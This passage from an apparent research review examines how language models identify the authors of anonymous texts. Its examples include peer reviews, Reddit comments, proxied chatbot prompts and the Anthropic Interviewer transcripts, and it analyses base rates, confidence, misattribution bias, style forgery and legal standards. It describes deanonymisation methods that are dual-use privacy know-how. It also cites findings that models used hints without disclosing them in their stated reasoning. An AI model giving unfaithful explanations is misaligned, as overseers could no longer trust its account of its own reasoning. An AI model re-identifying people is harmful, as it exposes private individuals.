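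Only 106 of the 1,559 reviews contained a self-citation, and about three quarters of Fable 5.2's correct answers came from reviews without one. A reviewer can easily delete self-citations, but doing so would not have prevented most of these identifications.

### What a model's stated reasons show

The explanations that models in this study gave for their answers generally cited both content and style. For a new story by Joyce Carol Oates, Fable 5.2 cited the subject matter and the fragmentary sentences together. On the ICML reviews, it was right more often when its explanation mentioned earlier research or technical reasoning, and less often when the explanation mentioned the review's layout. This fits the idea that content identifies reviewers, but a model might also mention layout because it has found nothing more distinctive.

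The facts in these explanations are mostly accurate. Gemini 4 Argon, using web search, judged 95.9% of 5,414 claims from several models' explanations to be supported. But the explanations contained only about one checkable claim for every 13 observations, and an observation can be true without being the reason the model chose that name.

An experiment on a related task, deciding whether a person or an AI wrote a text, shows that the evidence a model cites can differ from what determines its verdict. Opus 5.5 cited a date in the text as evidence that the text was older than language models in 9.5% of its explanations for texts by people. But when Desai and colleagues changed every year to 2026 in 190 documents, at most four of its verdicts changed on either question it answered, no more than when they ran the same prompt twice. Pairs of models also reached the same verdict 96 to 98% of the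 time but often disagreed about which evidence had decided it.

Research on other tasks is similarly mixed. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites experiments in which models used a hint to answer a question without mentioning it in their written reasoning. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that such explanations are unlikely to come from genuine introspection. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten older open models to edit a text just enough to reverse their own verdict on it. Asking for a rationale first made the edits look more like human explanations but no more reliable at reversing the verdict.

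Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They had 18 models answer questions, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explain their answers. They then asked other models to predict what the first models would answer in slightly different cases. Showing the predicting models the explanations eliminated 11 to 37% of their errors. A model's own explanation also helped more than an explanation from another model that had given the same answer, which suggests some self-knowledge. However, 5 to 15% of the explanations misled every model that tried to use them.

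None of this work involved authorship. A model's explanation gives an investigator useful leads, since anyone can check, for example, whether a review cites a certain paper. But it is poor evidence of how much the model relied on style. A better test would be to change the spelling or remove the citation and ask again.

### Whether "stylometric" is the right word

Delta and ECHO's masked features are stylometric in the strict sense. The cross-genre system arguably is too, although nobody can list what it measures. The matching process that Lermen and colleagues built is not, because it reduces posts to facts before comparing them. The test by Gloire and Mitra is not either, because the models mostly seem to have used what they knew about each researcher's field.

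It is harder to tell whether models rely on style or content when they name the author of a single text. For peer reviews and other specialist writing, content probably contributes more, though ECHO, the only direct comparison here, did not test naming from memory. This could differ for fiction or casual conversation, where writers reveal fewer technical interests. "Authorship attribution" is the more accurate term for what these models do because it does not imply that the evidence is style.

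## When an identification can be trusted

The accuracy figures so far mostly come from tests in which the anonymous writer was among the candidates. Outside a test, an investigator often doesn't know whether the writer is among them. If the writer usually isn't, even a good system will produce mostly wrong names.

### Base rates

Lermen and colleagues give a formula for this effect. It starts from the base rate π, the share of queries that have a true match in the candidate pool, where a query is one anonymous account or text. Three other rates describe the system:

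- The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of queries with a match for which the system names the right person. This is the same as recall.
- The false match rate (FMR) is the share of those same queries for which it names the wrong person.
- The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the share of queries without a match for which it names anyone at all.

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi\,\text{TPR}}{\pi\,(\text{TPR} + \text{FMR}) + (1-\pi)\,\text{FPIR}}$$

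Suppose the three rates are 0.5, 0.03 and 0.02. For 10,000 queries, the results would be:

| Queries with a match | Right names | Wrong names (match exists) | Wrong names (no match exists) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 300 | 0 | 94% |
| 5,000 | 2,500 | 150 | 100 | 91% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 30 | 180 | 70% |
| 100 | 50 | 3 | 198 | 20% |

The system is the same in every row. When only one query in a hundred has a match, about four out of five names it gives are wrong. Out of 10,000 queries, it names someone for 2% of the 9,900 without a match, which gives 198 wrong names, and correctly identifies half of the 100 with a match, which gives 50 right ones.

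Real base rates vary widely. For 84% of the ICML reviews tested, the reviewer was on the public list, while Netflix had published records for only about an eighth of its subscribers. An employer who knows that one of 50 employees wrote a leaked memo has a base rate of 100%. If the same employer compares every account on a large forum with the staff list, hardly any of the accounts will belong to an employee, and most of the identifications could be wrong.

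### Declining to answer

A system can compensate for a low base rate by answering only when it is very confident. Lermen and colleagues tested this on the split Reddit histories, with 5,000 people who had a match in the pool and 5,000 who did not. They measured the three rates at different confidence thresholds and put various base rates into the formula. Recall at 90% precision fell as matches became rarer but levelled off at about 9%, even when only one query in 10,000 had a match.

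That result is less secure than it sounds. In a million queries at this base rate, 100 people have a match and the system finds nine of them. To reach 90% precision, it can make only one false identification among the other 999,900 queries. But the test included only 5,000 people without a match, so even one false identification among them would imply about 200 in a million. The 9% figure must therefore come from a threshold at which the test recorded none. With FPIR at zero, π cancels out of the formula, which is why recall stops falling.

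Even with no errors found in 5,000 cases, the true error rate could be as high as three in 5,000 by the usual 95% standard, which would mean about 600 wrong names for every nine right ones. The experiment shows that strict thresholds remove most false matches, but it was too small to establish 90% precision when matches are this rare. It also left out the method's final ranking step, so the complete method might do better.

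Desai and colleagues tested how Claude Fable 5.2 responds when it isn't pressed to name an author. Their main instructions told the model to give its best answer even when unsure, while a shorter version only asked who wrote the text. On 500 public peer reviews, the main instructions produced 442 names, of which 134 were correct, and the shorter version produced 294, of which 128 were correct. Pressing for an answer thus produced 148 more names but only six more correct ones. On 500 Reddit comments, it produced 184 more names and 24 more correct ones. Both samples included extra texts by well-known or familiar writers, so the share of correct names would probably be lower for texts in general.

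### Stated confidence

The models in this study also gave a confidence level with each name. The table covers the stories, papers, Reddit comments and public reviews, including texts that were probably AI-generated.

| Model | All answers right | Answers with at least 25% confidence | Of those, right | Wrong with at least 80% confidence (share of all answers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 27.0% | 25.0% | 86.6% | 0.3% |
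| Claude Opus 5.5 | 16.9% | 18.1% | 76.2% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 16.7% | 28.7% | 52.8% | 3.1% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 14.8% | 26.7% | 52.6% | 3.3% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10.9% | 16.0% | 52.2% | 1.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.4% | 72.0% | 7.4% | 5.1% |

Fable 5.2 was right 87% of the time when it stated at least 25% confidence. Those answers made up a quarter of the total but included about 80% of its correct identifications. Only about 7% of its less confident answers were right. A user who took "25%" literally would therefore discard most of the model's best answers.

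The same confidence level means something very different when it comes from another model. DeepSeek stated at least 25% confidence in most of its answers, and 93% of those answers were wrong. It gave almost as many wrong names with at least 80% confidence as it gave right names in total. As in Wen and Li's tests, a confidence level means little until someone has checked that model on texts whose authors are known.

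Desai and colleagues conclude that someone who relies on the strongest model's confident answers will be right almost every time. That also depends on how common recognisable authors are. Out of 1,000 answers in this test, Fable 5.2 gave about 217 right names and 33 wrong ones with at least 25% confidence. If recognisable authors were ten times rarer and the number of confident mistakes stayed the same, there would be about 22 right names and 33 wrong ones. A higher confidence threshold would help, but the study doesn't report how many correct answers would remain.

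### Asking more than once

Running a model several times on the same text is another way to judge whether to trust its answer. Fable 5.2's overall accuracy on Reddit comments stayed between 29.9% and 31.1% over five runs, but it gave the same answer all five times for only 404 of 1,240 comments.

Of those 404 answers, 310 (77%) were right, compared with only about 30% of single answers, so agreement between runs is useful evidence. But for the other 94 comments, the model gave the same wrong answer all five times. Repeating the question exposes random guesses but not a mistake the model makes every time, such as confusing two users who discuss the same subject in the same way.

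Stability also depended on the model's familiarity rating. Fable 5.2 was right in all five runs for 93% of comments by the users it rated most familiar, and for 0.4% of comments by users it rated completely unfamiliar. A name is probably a guess if the model rates that person as unfamiliar.

### Wrong names and who receives them

One model can be more accurate than another and still give more wrong names. Adewumi and colleagues counted wrong names separately from answers that gave no name. On passages from Tobias Smollett's *Ferdinand Count Fathom*, Mixtral gave the right author 14% of the time and a wrong one 83% of the time. Gemma-7B was never right, but it gave a wrong name for only 25% of the passages and no name for the rest. If wrong names do serious harm, Gemma was the safer model on this book, although Mixtral was much more accurate overall.

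Some people are also more likely than others to be falsely matched. In *Quantifying Misattribution Unfairness in Authorship Attribution*, Alipoormolabashi, Patel and Balasubramanian (2025) tested five embedding models on Reddit comments, blogs and fan fiction. They counted how often each author appeared in the top ten results for texts by somebody else. If errors fell at random, everyone would appear about equally often. The worst-affected author appeared almost ten times as often as expected with LUAR, the most accurate model on Reddit, and 39 times as often as expected with a general-purpose embedding model.

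The people most at risk of being wrongly identified were those whose embeddings lay near the average for all writers. Their writing is moderately similar to almost everyone's, so they often turn up in searches. They also tended to be harder to find when they were the author. A high ranking is therefore weaker evidence against someone who writes in an ordinary way than against someone with unusual habits. An investigator can check how often a suspect turns up by searching with many unrelated texts. Overall accuracy figures don't reveal the problem. LUAR placed the right blogger in the top eight 97% of the time, but it was among the worst of the five models at spreading the risk of misidentification evenly across bloggers.

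Alipoormolabashi and colleagues did not examine demographic groups, but Berman, Chang and colleagues (2026) did in *Attribution Bias in Large Language Models*. They studied a related task, naming the author of a quotation. Fame strongly affects this task, so they matched authors from different groups by the number of Google results for their names. One of their two datasets contained 7,964 quotations, split equally among Black women, Black men, White women and White men.

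GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 named the right author for about a quarter of these quotations. Both were about ten percentage points more accurate for White men than for any other group. In the second dataset, which covered four racial groups, nine of the 11 models were at least twice as accurate for White authors as for Asian or Latino authors.

How often the models named anyone without being asked for an author also varied with the author's race and gender. When the researchers asked only for a quotation's context, GPT-5.1 named nobody for 47% of quotations by White men and 64% of those by Black women. The gaps were much smaller when the material given to the model included the author's name.

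These results suggest that anonymous writers whom models recognise less often may be better protected, but that models may also be more likely to attribute their work to somebody else. The study doesn't show who received the wrong names, so it's unclear which groups face more false accusations. Recognising a quotation also depends on having seen it with its author's name, which isn't true of recognising the author of a new text. Search results are a rough measure of fame, particularly for people with common names.

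### Forged matches

A correct stylistic match can still point to the wrong person if someone else has imitated that person's style. Desai and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 the usernames of 565 Reddit accounts and the forum each one used, but no samples of their writing, and asked it to write two comments in each user's style. They then asked the same model who had written the imitations.

| Accounts | Number | Opus 5.5 named the target from at least one imitation |
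|---|---|---|
| Familiar, and identified from real comments | 166 | 74 (45%) |
| Familiar, but not identified from real comments | 219 | 9 (4%) |
| Not familiar, but identified from real comments | 31 | 5 (16%) |
| Neither | 149 | 0 |

The people a model identifies most easily are also the easiest for it to imitate. Someone could use a model to write a threat in the style of a well-known forum user, and a model asked to identify the writer might name that user with no sign that the answer was wrong.

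The test has an important limitation, because the same model wrote and judged the imitations. Opus 5.5 may have reproduced its own idea of a user and then recognised it, while a person who knew the user's posts might not be fooled. An earlier paper, *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods*, found that LLM imitations did not fool methods built to compare texts. It is therefore sensible to check a match with a separate method and genuine writing samples, although newer models may imitate people better.

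The possibility of forgery also helps people deny what they really wrote. In *Occluded Oculus*, Dilworth (2026) treats plausible deniability as a success for a writer trying to avoid identification, even if the method still points to the right person. The paper cites Srivastava and colleagues, who concluded that imitation by language models weakens the assumption that style is hard to forge.

### Two public disputes

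Similarities between a text and one writer's work are weak evidence of authorship until someone has compared the text just as carefully with the work of other possible authors. The best-known mistake in modern attribution, which predates large language models, illustrates this. In the 1990s the American scholar Donald Foster used rare words and other features of style to argue that Shakespeare had written *A Funeral Elegy*, a poem published in 1612 under the initials W. S. Several scholars disagreed, but three major American editions of Shakespeare included the poem. In 2002 the French scholar Gilles Monsarrat argued that its language was much closer to the playwright John Ford's, and Foster accepted that he had been wrong.

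A more recent dispute, in May 2026, concerned a story that went on to win the Commonwealth Short Story Prize. Critics accused its author of having written it with AI. The magazine *Granta*, which had published it, asked Claude whether AI had written it, and many people mocked the magazine for relying on a chatbot. The author was ultimately cleared of misconduct.

Desai and colleagues argue that *Granta* was only a few months early, since the best models now match specialised detectors. In their tests, Gemini 4 Carbon wrongly labelled the prose of one of 9,687 human documents as AI-written. However, it also flagged 0.5% of 812 newer news articles that a commercial detector had labelled human. Some of the flagged articles may have been AI-written, but if all the flags were mistakes, a competition with 10,000 honest entrants would produce about 50 false accusations, compared with one at the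 lower rate.

### What courts and forensic linguists require

Courts have no single test for authorship evidence. In United States federal courts, the main standards come from Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence and the Supreme Court's 1993 decision in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*. The side offering an expert must show that the testimony probably rests on sufficient facts and reliable methods, reliably applied to the case. Judges can consider whether the method has been tested and peer reviewed, its error rate, the standards that control its use, and whether experts in the field generally accept it.

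A language model's answer meets some of these conditions better than others. Researchers can test the models and have begun to publish error rates, but a rate measured on peer reviews may not apply to a threatening letter. Nobody has established standard procedures for using the models. An opposing expert might also get a different answer from the same model, or find that the company that made it has withdrawn it.

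Forensic linguists generally want known writing by the suspect that resembles the disputed text in type and date, as well as writing by other plausible authors. They also want evidence that the method works on texts of the same kind and length. Many forensic scientists favour reporting the result as a likelihood ratio, as Mosteller and Wallace did for each word in the Federalist papers. The expert reports only that ratio and leaves the initial odds to the court.

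This separation matters because a suspect can be unlikely to be the author even when the ratio is large. Suppose the evidence is 1,000 times more probable if the suspect wrote a letter than if someone else did, but 10,000 people could have written it and nothing else distinguishes them. The initial odds are 1 to 9,999, so the final odds are about 1 to 10, or a 9% probability that the suspect wrote it. A chatbot that returns a name and a confidence level doesn't separate the ratio from the initial odds. Its answer may partly reflect how famous the person is, which isn't evidence that they had the opportunity to write the letter.

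Courts have sometimes admitted an expert's comparison of writing styles but excluded the expert's conclusion about authorship. In *United States v. Van Wyk* (2000), a federal court in New Jersey allowed an FBI expert to describe similarities between the defendant's known writing and disputed texts, but did not let him testify that the defendant had written the disputed texts.

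## Re-identifying people in chat logs and interview transcripts

People write to chatbots differently from how they write to other people. Many prompts are just one or two sentences of instruction, which show little of the writer's style. But a chat log also contains the user's questions, code, and the emails, contracts and drafts they pasted in. Removing names leaves most of this in place. Code can contain file paths and project names that point to its owner, and a pasted document may describe the user's employer or illness in detail. Pasted text also makes style harder to compare, because somebody else may have written it.

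Chatbots also ask questions, which draw more information out of users. Ko and colleagues give the example of knee pain. Someone using a search engine types "knee pain" and gets a list of links, but a chatbot may ask how the injury happened, and the user may reply with a date, a place and a sport.

How much an observer can learn from a chat log depends on what they can compare it with. The company that runs the chatbot usually knows who its customers are, so it only needs to identify people who hide their identity. It is well placed to do this because it can compare an anonymous conversation with all those it holds under customers' names. People outside the company may also read the logs. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports on a proposed class action in which two ChatGPT users allege that outside companies review conversations without users' consent.

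Someone who downloads a released dataset normally has no named conversations and must search the public web for matching facts. A party that obtains logs through a court order is in much the same position, but the court limits what it may do with them. A thief faces no such limits, and stolen logs may still have account names attached, which makes re-identification unnecessary.

### Matching anonymous prompts to known customers

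Several companies offer access to chatbots through an anonymising proxy, a service that passes on prompts without the user's internet address or account details. The chatbot's provider still sees the text, and Pham, Sheils and colleagues tested whether a provider could use it to identify which of its existing customers wrote it (*Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity from LLM Providers?*, 2026).

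The researchers used users' messages from real conversations in two public datasets. WildChat contains conversations with OpenAI's models, and SWE-Chat contains conversations between software developers and coding agents, mainly Claude Code. WildChat has no account names, so the researchers treated all conversations with the same scrambled internet address, browser details and language setting as one user's. They grouped SWE-Chat conversations by the developer's username on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, or by project name if there was no username. They removed file paths, web addresses, usernames and project names from the SWE-Chat prompts.

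Pham and colleagues then sorted the conversations by date and treated the latest quarter as anonymous, as if everyone had switched to a proxy on the same day. The earlier conversations served as the provider's named records. An embedding model from Google turned each conversation into 3,072 numbers. In the simplest attack, the program assigned an anonymous conversation to whoever had written the closest earlier one, or gave no answer if its confidence was too low.

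Some people in the latest quarter had no earlier conversations, so the right answer for them was "no match". The success rates below are for a threshold at which the program wrongly matched at least one conversation for 10% of these newcomers.

| | WildChat | SWE-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Users in the dataset | 25,357 | 146 |
| Conversations | 172,509 | 3,989 |
| Median words per conversation | 45 | 58 |
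| Returning users to identify | about 500 to 1,500 | about 30 |
| Returning users correctly matched at least once | up to about 10% | about 50 to 75% |
| Same figure for random guessing | 1% or less | 5% or less |

The SWE-Chat result is less reliable than it looks. There were about 30 people to find, so each one changes the rate by about three percentage points. Developers also tend to return to the same project, so the program may have matched the project rather than the person. Where a project name was used in place of a username, matching the project was enough.

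The WildChat result covers far more people, but its definition of a user is rough. Someone with a phone and a laptop counts as two people, which Pham and colleagues say can only lower the measured success rate. But coworkers who share an office connection and use the same browser and language would count as one person, so linking one coworker's conversation to another's would count as a success.

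A 10% error rate among newcomers also matters a lot when the success rate is only 10%. Suppose a proxy has 1,000 users, half of whom the provider already knows. At the WildChat rates, the provider would correctly match about 50 known customers and wrongly match about 50 newcomers, so at least half of its matches would be wrong. At the SWE-Chat rates, it would correctly match 250 to 375 known customers and still wrongly match about 50 newcomers.

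The success rate fell when several months separated the named and anonymous conversations, although it stayed well above chance. Adding more old records did not necessarily help, because this also added more candidates.

The provider can also group anonymous conversations by author without knowing anyone's name. Pham and colleagues scored the groupings from 0 to 1 by combining two averages over all conversations: the share of a conversation's group written by the same author, and the share of that author's conversations in the group. The best methods scored about 0.45 to 0.6 on SWE-Chat and 0.4 to 0.5 on WildChat, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for simple baselines. Grouping makes other attacks easier, since details from several conversations may identify someone when those from one do not.

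### Why the defences had little effect

Pham and colleagues tried several ways of altering the prompts before the provider received them. They used StyleRemix to rewrite the prompts in a uniform style, formal and in the active voice. A scrubber from the proxy service OpenAnonymity replaces names of people, organisations and places with placeholders and removes unusual punctuation and catchphrases. PromptEmbad, which the researchers designed, leaves the prompts unchanged but adds a final message intended to make the embedding model represent the conversation as being about a random topic.

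None of the first three methods substantially reduced the share of users whom the program matched at least once. PromptEmbad made it harder to group conversations by author, but a provider that knew about it could look for the message it adds. A fourth method replaces words at random in a way that gives a mathematical privacy guarantee. It made the conversations unintelligible, and the program still matched 40 to 50% of the SWE-Chat users.

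The way the study counts success explains part of this. One correct match is enough to expose a user, so a defence has to work on every conversation. Suppose someone has ten anonymous conversations and the program has a 10% chance of matching each one. If the chances are independent, the probability of at least one match is:

$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 0.65$$

A defence that halved the risk for each conversation would only lower this to 40%. The other reason is that rewriting and scrubbing keep the subject of a conversation, because the user still needs a useful answer, and these embeddings respond strongly to subject.

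### PromptPrint

Patel, Narayan and Patel (2026), in *PromptPrint*, studied which features of a prompt identify its author. They also used WildChat, but took only the opening message of each conversation, because users may start to copy the chatbot's wording later on. They collected 20 of these messages from each of 1,034 active users. The median message was only 98 characters long, about the length of a sentence.

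In each round of the test, the program was trained on 16 messages from each of about 828 users and then had to identify who wrote messages that weren't in the training set. Random guessing would be right about 0.1% of the time.

| What the program compared | Right user ranked first |
|---|---|
| Words and word pairs, combined with sentence embeddings | 64.2% |
| Words and word pairs | 63.0% |
| Short sequences of characters | 54.2% |
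| Sentence embeddings | 52.4% |
| Ten style features | 24.9% |

The ten style features include average word and sentence length, the share of punctuation and capital letters, and the proportions of nouns, verbs and adjectives, but not the words themselves.

Patel and colleagues conclude from the success of word counts that users are identifiable by their choice of words and not by the meaning of their prompts. But the experiment doesn't separate the two, because someone who often asks about tax will often use the word "tax", and the program counted such words too. Accuracy hardly changed when the researchers replaced up to 30% of the adjectives and adverbs with synonyms, as one would expect if the program relied mainly on nouns and verbs, which reveal the topic.

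When software paraphrased every test message, the best method's accuracy fell from 64.2% to 42.9%. That is still hundreds of times better than chance, although Patel and colleagues say that paraphrasing removes the signal entirely. The program was trained only on unaltered messages, so an investigator who expected paraphrasing might recover some of the lost accuracy by also paraphrasing the messages whose authors are known.

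### Style that differs between people but doesn't name them

The style features produced what Patel and colleagues call a paradox. They named the right user only 24.9% of the time, the worst result of any method, but had the highest score on a measure of how well they separated users overall. The measure is:

$$d' = \frac{|\mu_g - \mu_i|}{\sqrt{(\sigma_g^2 + \sigma_i^2)/2}}$$

Here $\mu_g$ and $\sigma_g$ are the mean and standard deviation of the similarity between a message and its own author's average profile. The other two symbols describe messages by people outside the pool, each compared with the pool profile it most resembles. The style features had a $d'$ of 0.95, versus 0.67 for word counts.

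Patel and colleagues explain that people have distinctive styles overall but vary them from prompt to prompt. Someone may write short commands when asking for code and long questions when asking about history. Both results could then be true, because a difference in averages can be large while individual cases overlap. Men are taller than women on average, for example, but height alone can't pick one man out of a crowd. If a $d'$ of 0.95 meant what it seems to, then about three times out of four a message would resemble its own author's profile more than a stranger's message resembled its best match. That is far from enough to single out one author among 828.

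The study's other figures suggest a simpler explanation. The formula uses the absolute difference between the two means, so it gives the same result whichever is larger. The AUC shows the direction, and for the style features it was 0.276, well below the 0.5 expected by chance. Strangers' messages therefore usually matched somebody in the pool better than users' messages matched their own profiles. This is unsurprising, since with ten rough features and hundreds of profiles, almost any message will resemble somebody's profile. Paraphrasing similarly raised the best method's $d'$ from 0.47 to 0.97 while its accuracy fell. The high score is therefore not good evidence that users have distinctive styles. The 24.9% is better evidence, because it is about 200 times the chance rate and comes from a separate program trained to tell the users apart.

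The best accuracy, 64.2%, is much higher than the 10% that Pham and colleagues reported for users of the same service, mostly because the tests differ. Every author in the 64.2% test was in the candidate pool. When Patel and colleagues added strangers and set a threshold that wrongly accepted 1% of the strangers' messages, the word-count method accepted only about 17% of messages by genuine users. Pham and colleagues also removed most conversations that began or ended with the same text, many of which came from automated programs. PromptPrint's filters did not include this step, and its sample favoured the heaviest users, so some of its successes may come from people who repeatedly pasted in the same template.

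### What masked conversations still reveal

Both of those attacks compare conversations with other conversations. Ko and colleagues instead tested what an outsider could learn from ChatGPT logs and the public web. They started with 1,916 conversations from their own research group and had GPT-5 choose 30 that contained personal context, leaving out any that were mostly debugging or grammar correction. They replaced names, email addresses and file paths with placeholders, then gave all 30 to an AI agent with web access.

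The agent named one person, and the researchers could confirm the name because at most 12 people had used the logs. The agent needed several clues to identify this person. Rough location and affiliation left a large group of candidates, the person's role and research topic narrowed it, and remarks about publications reduced it to a few. The agent then chose among them by comparing the timing of events in the conversations with public career histories. From the rest of the material, it could only partly describe whoever had written it.

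One success among at most 12 people is weak evidence of how often this would work. Researchers are also easier to find than most people because their publications and career histories are online. But the result shows that masking direct identifiers, the usual treatment for released chat data, can leave enough information to identify someone.

### The Anthropic Interviewer transcripts

On 4 December 2025, Anthropic released transcripts of 1,250 interviews about how people use AI at work. An AI system conducted the interviews, 125 of which were with scientists, and asked each scientist to describe a recent project from first idea to final result. Anthropic had removed some identifying details, but such a description can closely match a published paper.

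Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, used a model to find 24 scientists' transcripts that mentioned published work, then had an agent search the web for the publications. The agent reported very high confidence for seven transcripts. Li compared these with the publications and accepted six of the matches, in which the methods, results, timing and team make-up agreed. The seventh project still seemed to be under review, so there was no paper to compare. Each attempt cost less than 50 cents and took about four minutes.

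Lermen and colleagues later ran their own agent on 33 scientists who had talked about past research. The agent named 11 and gave no answer for 22. The researchers judged nine of the names correct and rejected two because the transcript contradicted the person's academic profile, which gives an estimated precision of 82%. Ko and colleagues also confirmed six identifications in the same dataset. The overlap among the three sets is unknown because the researchers kept the names private.

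Neither Li nor Lermen and colleagues could fully verify their counts, because they had no list of participants to check against. They could only judge how well a transcript fitted a publication or profile. A close fit is strong evidence that the participant worked on a particular project, but weaker evidence of who the participant was, since a paper with five authors fits all five. Some of Li's six cases involved a thesis, which has a single author, but in others the match may only have narrowed the identity to a research team. The two rejected names could still be correct if a participant misremembered a detail or a profile was out of date.

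The 82% would be uncertain even if every judgement were right, because nine successes out of 11 give a standard 95% confidence interval of about 48% to 98%. It is also not clear that nine is an improvement on Li's six, because the two studies searched different selections of transcripts.

Some of what the scientists said could embarrass them. Li found participants who doubted their own technical skills, criticised colleagues or described uses of AI that their institutions might not allow. The risk of identification also grows as more of the projects they discussed are published after the interview.

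Li told Anthropic about the results the day after the release and suggested taking the dataset down and asking participants for consent again. Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts and had been advised not to share identifying information if they wanted to stay anonymous. It called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". Anthropic clarified the dataset's description but had taken no further action by 8 January 2026. The advice not to share identifying information would have been hard to follow, because participants had to guess which details of their work a search agent could use while an interviewer kept asking for more.

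### Court-ordered chat logs

The largest known transfer of chat logs to outsiders came from a copyright case. The *New York Times* sued OpenAI in December 2023, and other publishers and authors brought related cases. The plaintiffs sought ChatGPT logs to show how often the chatbot reproduced their work. National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs asked for 120 million conversations in July 2025 and OpenAI offered 20 million with identifying details removed. In October, OpenAI proposed to search that sample itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' works.

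In November 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million chat logs. OpenAI (2025) objected that more than 99.99% of them had nothing to do with the claims, which would leave fewer than 2,000 relevant logs. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026. He agreed that unrelated conversations could matter to OpenAI's defence that its use of the articles was fair. He also agreed that three safeguards protected users well enough: the reduction from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, the removal of identifying details, and a protective order limiting how the parties use the evidence.

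OpenAI says in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* that it has complied, and that it masked personal information and set up access controls to stop the *Times* from copying or printing irrelevant conversations. The sample covers December 2022 to November 2024 and leaves out business and education customers, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025).

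The size of the sample may protect users more than the masking does. If OpenAI held 20 billion conversations, a random sample of 20 million would include one in a thousand. Someone with several hundred conversations would probably have none in the sample and would rarely have more than one. That would make it hard to combine clues from several conversations, which the agent did with the research group's logs. Sampling doesn't protect a person whose one sampled conversation contains a full CV or a detailed account of a lawsuit.

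In March 2026, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs another 88 million conversations. Whitford and Rubenfeld (2026) describe these conversations as anonymous in *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases*. The parties still had to discuss how to protect users' privacy.

In July the publishers asked the court to sanction OpenAI (News Plaintiffs, 2026). Among other things, they accuse it of deleting billions of conversations and of redacting the sample of 20 million so heavily that it became "unusable". They want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample at all. OpenAI has defended its limits on sharing logs as protection for users, and no decision on the sanctions appears to have been reported. In early November 2026 the publishers were also still waiting for a summary judgment ruling, which could settle some or all of the claims without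 a trial (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

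## Writing held in training data and in assistants' memory

A company can delete a chat log, at least in principle, but it can't delete one person's writing from a trained model in the same way, because the model doesn't hold that writing as a separate record. The model can learn to recognise someone's writing during training. Chatbot memory features are more like ordinary records, since they keep notes about a user outside the model and add them to later conversations. Those notes can include the user's name, so the model may not need to recognise their writing to identify them.

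### Why deleting posts does not make a model forget

Training changes a model's weights in a long series of small steps. At each step $t$, the program measures the model's prediction error $L$ on a batch of text $B_t$ and moves the weights $\theta$ slightly in the direction that reduces it:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \nabla L(B_t, \theta_t)$$

The constant $\eta$ controls how far the weights move at each training step. One person's forum posts may appear in thousands of batches, mixed with text by other people. Nobody can subtract the posts' effect afterwards, because every later step started from weights that the posts had already changed. The only sure way to remove their influence is to retrain the model without them, which would cost too much to do for each request.

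Deleting posts today doesn't change existing models, as Desai and colleagues point out. A future model may learn less about the writer, unless its developer reuses an older dataset or finds copies in archives or other people's quotations. Deletion is more useful against agents that search the web, because it can remove the pages they would find.

This risk differs from verbatim memorisation, in which a model reproduces a passage from its training data word for word. Researchers can test for memorisation by giving a model the start of a passage and checking whether it continues correctly. Developers can reduce it by removing duplicate texts before training or by blocking long exact matches in a model's answers. Blocking exact matches would not stop a model from identifying who wrote a new text, because it can do so without quoting anything. Claude Fable 5.2 identified who wrote many unpublished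 peer reviews.

Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* explains that models identify general patterns and do not store text as a database does. This reasonably addresses concerns about copying, but a person's writing habits are also patterns that a model could learn.

### Training on users' conversations

Chatbot companies also train models on conversations with their users. The table shows the rules for personal accounts. The OpenAI and Anthropic entries are based on the companies' help pages as of August 2026, mainly OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* and Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?* For Google, the default comes from Google (2024) and the rest from Google (2026).

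| Company | Default | If the user turns training off | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | On | OpenAI does not train on new conversations | If the user rates an answer, OpenAI may train on the whole conversation |
| Anthropic | On unless the user turns it off | Anthropic leaves new and stored chats out of future training, but they remain in finished models and in training already under way | Anthropic may use chats that the user rates or that its safety systems flag |
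| Google | On for adults in November 2024 | Google still uses chats to answer the user and to protect itself and the public, sometimes with human reviewers | The setting does not cover anonymised data that Google makes from chats |

Anthropic used to train on consumer chats only if users opted in. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, describes the change to requiring users to opt out. The change took effect on 8 October 2025, after Anthropic postponed it from September. Anthropic itself describes the setting as a choice to allow training.

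Users can also keep a single conversation out of training data. OpenAI does not train on its Temporary Chats, and according to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company does not train on Incognito chats unless its safety systems flag them. OpenAI does not train on business or API data by default. Desai and colleagues relied on terms like these when they sent private peer reviews to most of the companies, because the reviews could otherwise have ended up in later training data.

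Opting out does little to prevent the kind of recognition that researchers have demonstrated, because models can learn to recognise people from public posts and articles, which these settings don't cover. Researchers have not shown that a model can name someone because it trained on that person's chats. Anthropic removes the link to the user's account before training and says that it filters or obfuscates sensitive data. The remaining risk comes from names inside the chats. If a user pastes in a signed letter or a CV and the filter misses the name, a model could learn to connect that name with the user's writing.

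### Removing usernames before training

Developers could weaken the link between a person's name and writing style by removing usernames from public text before training, so that a forum comment is no longer a labelled example of its author's writing.

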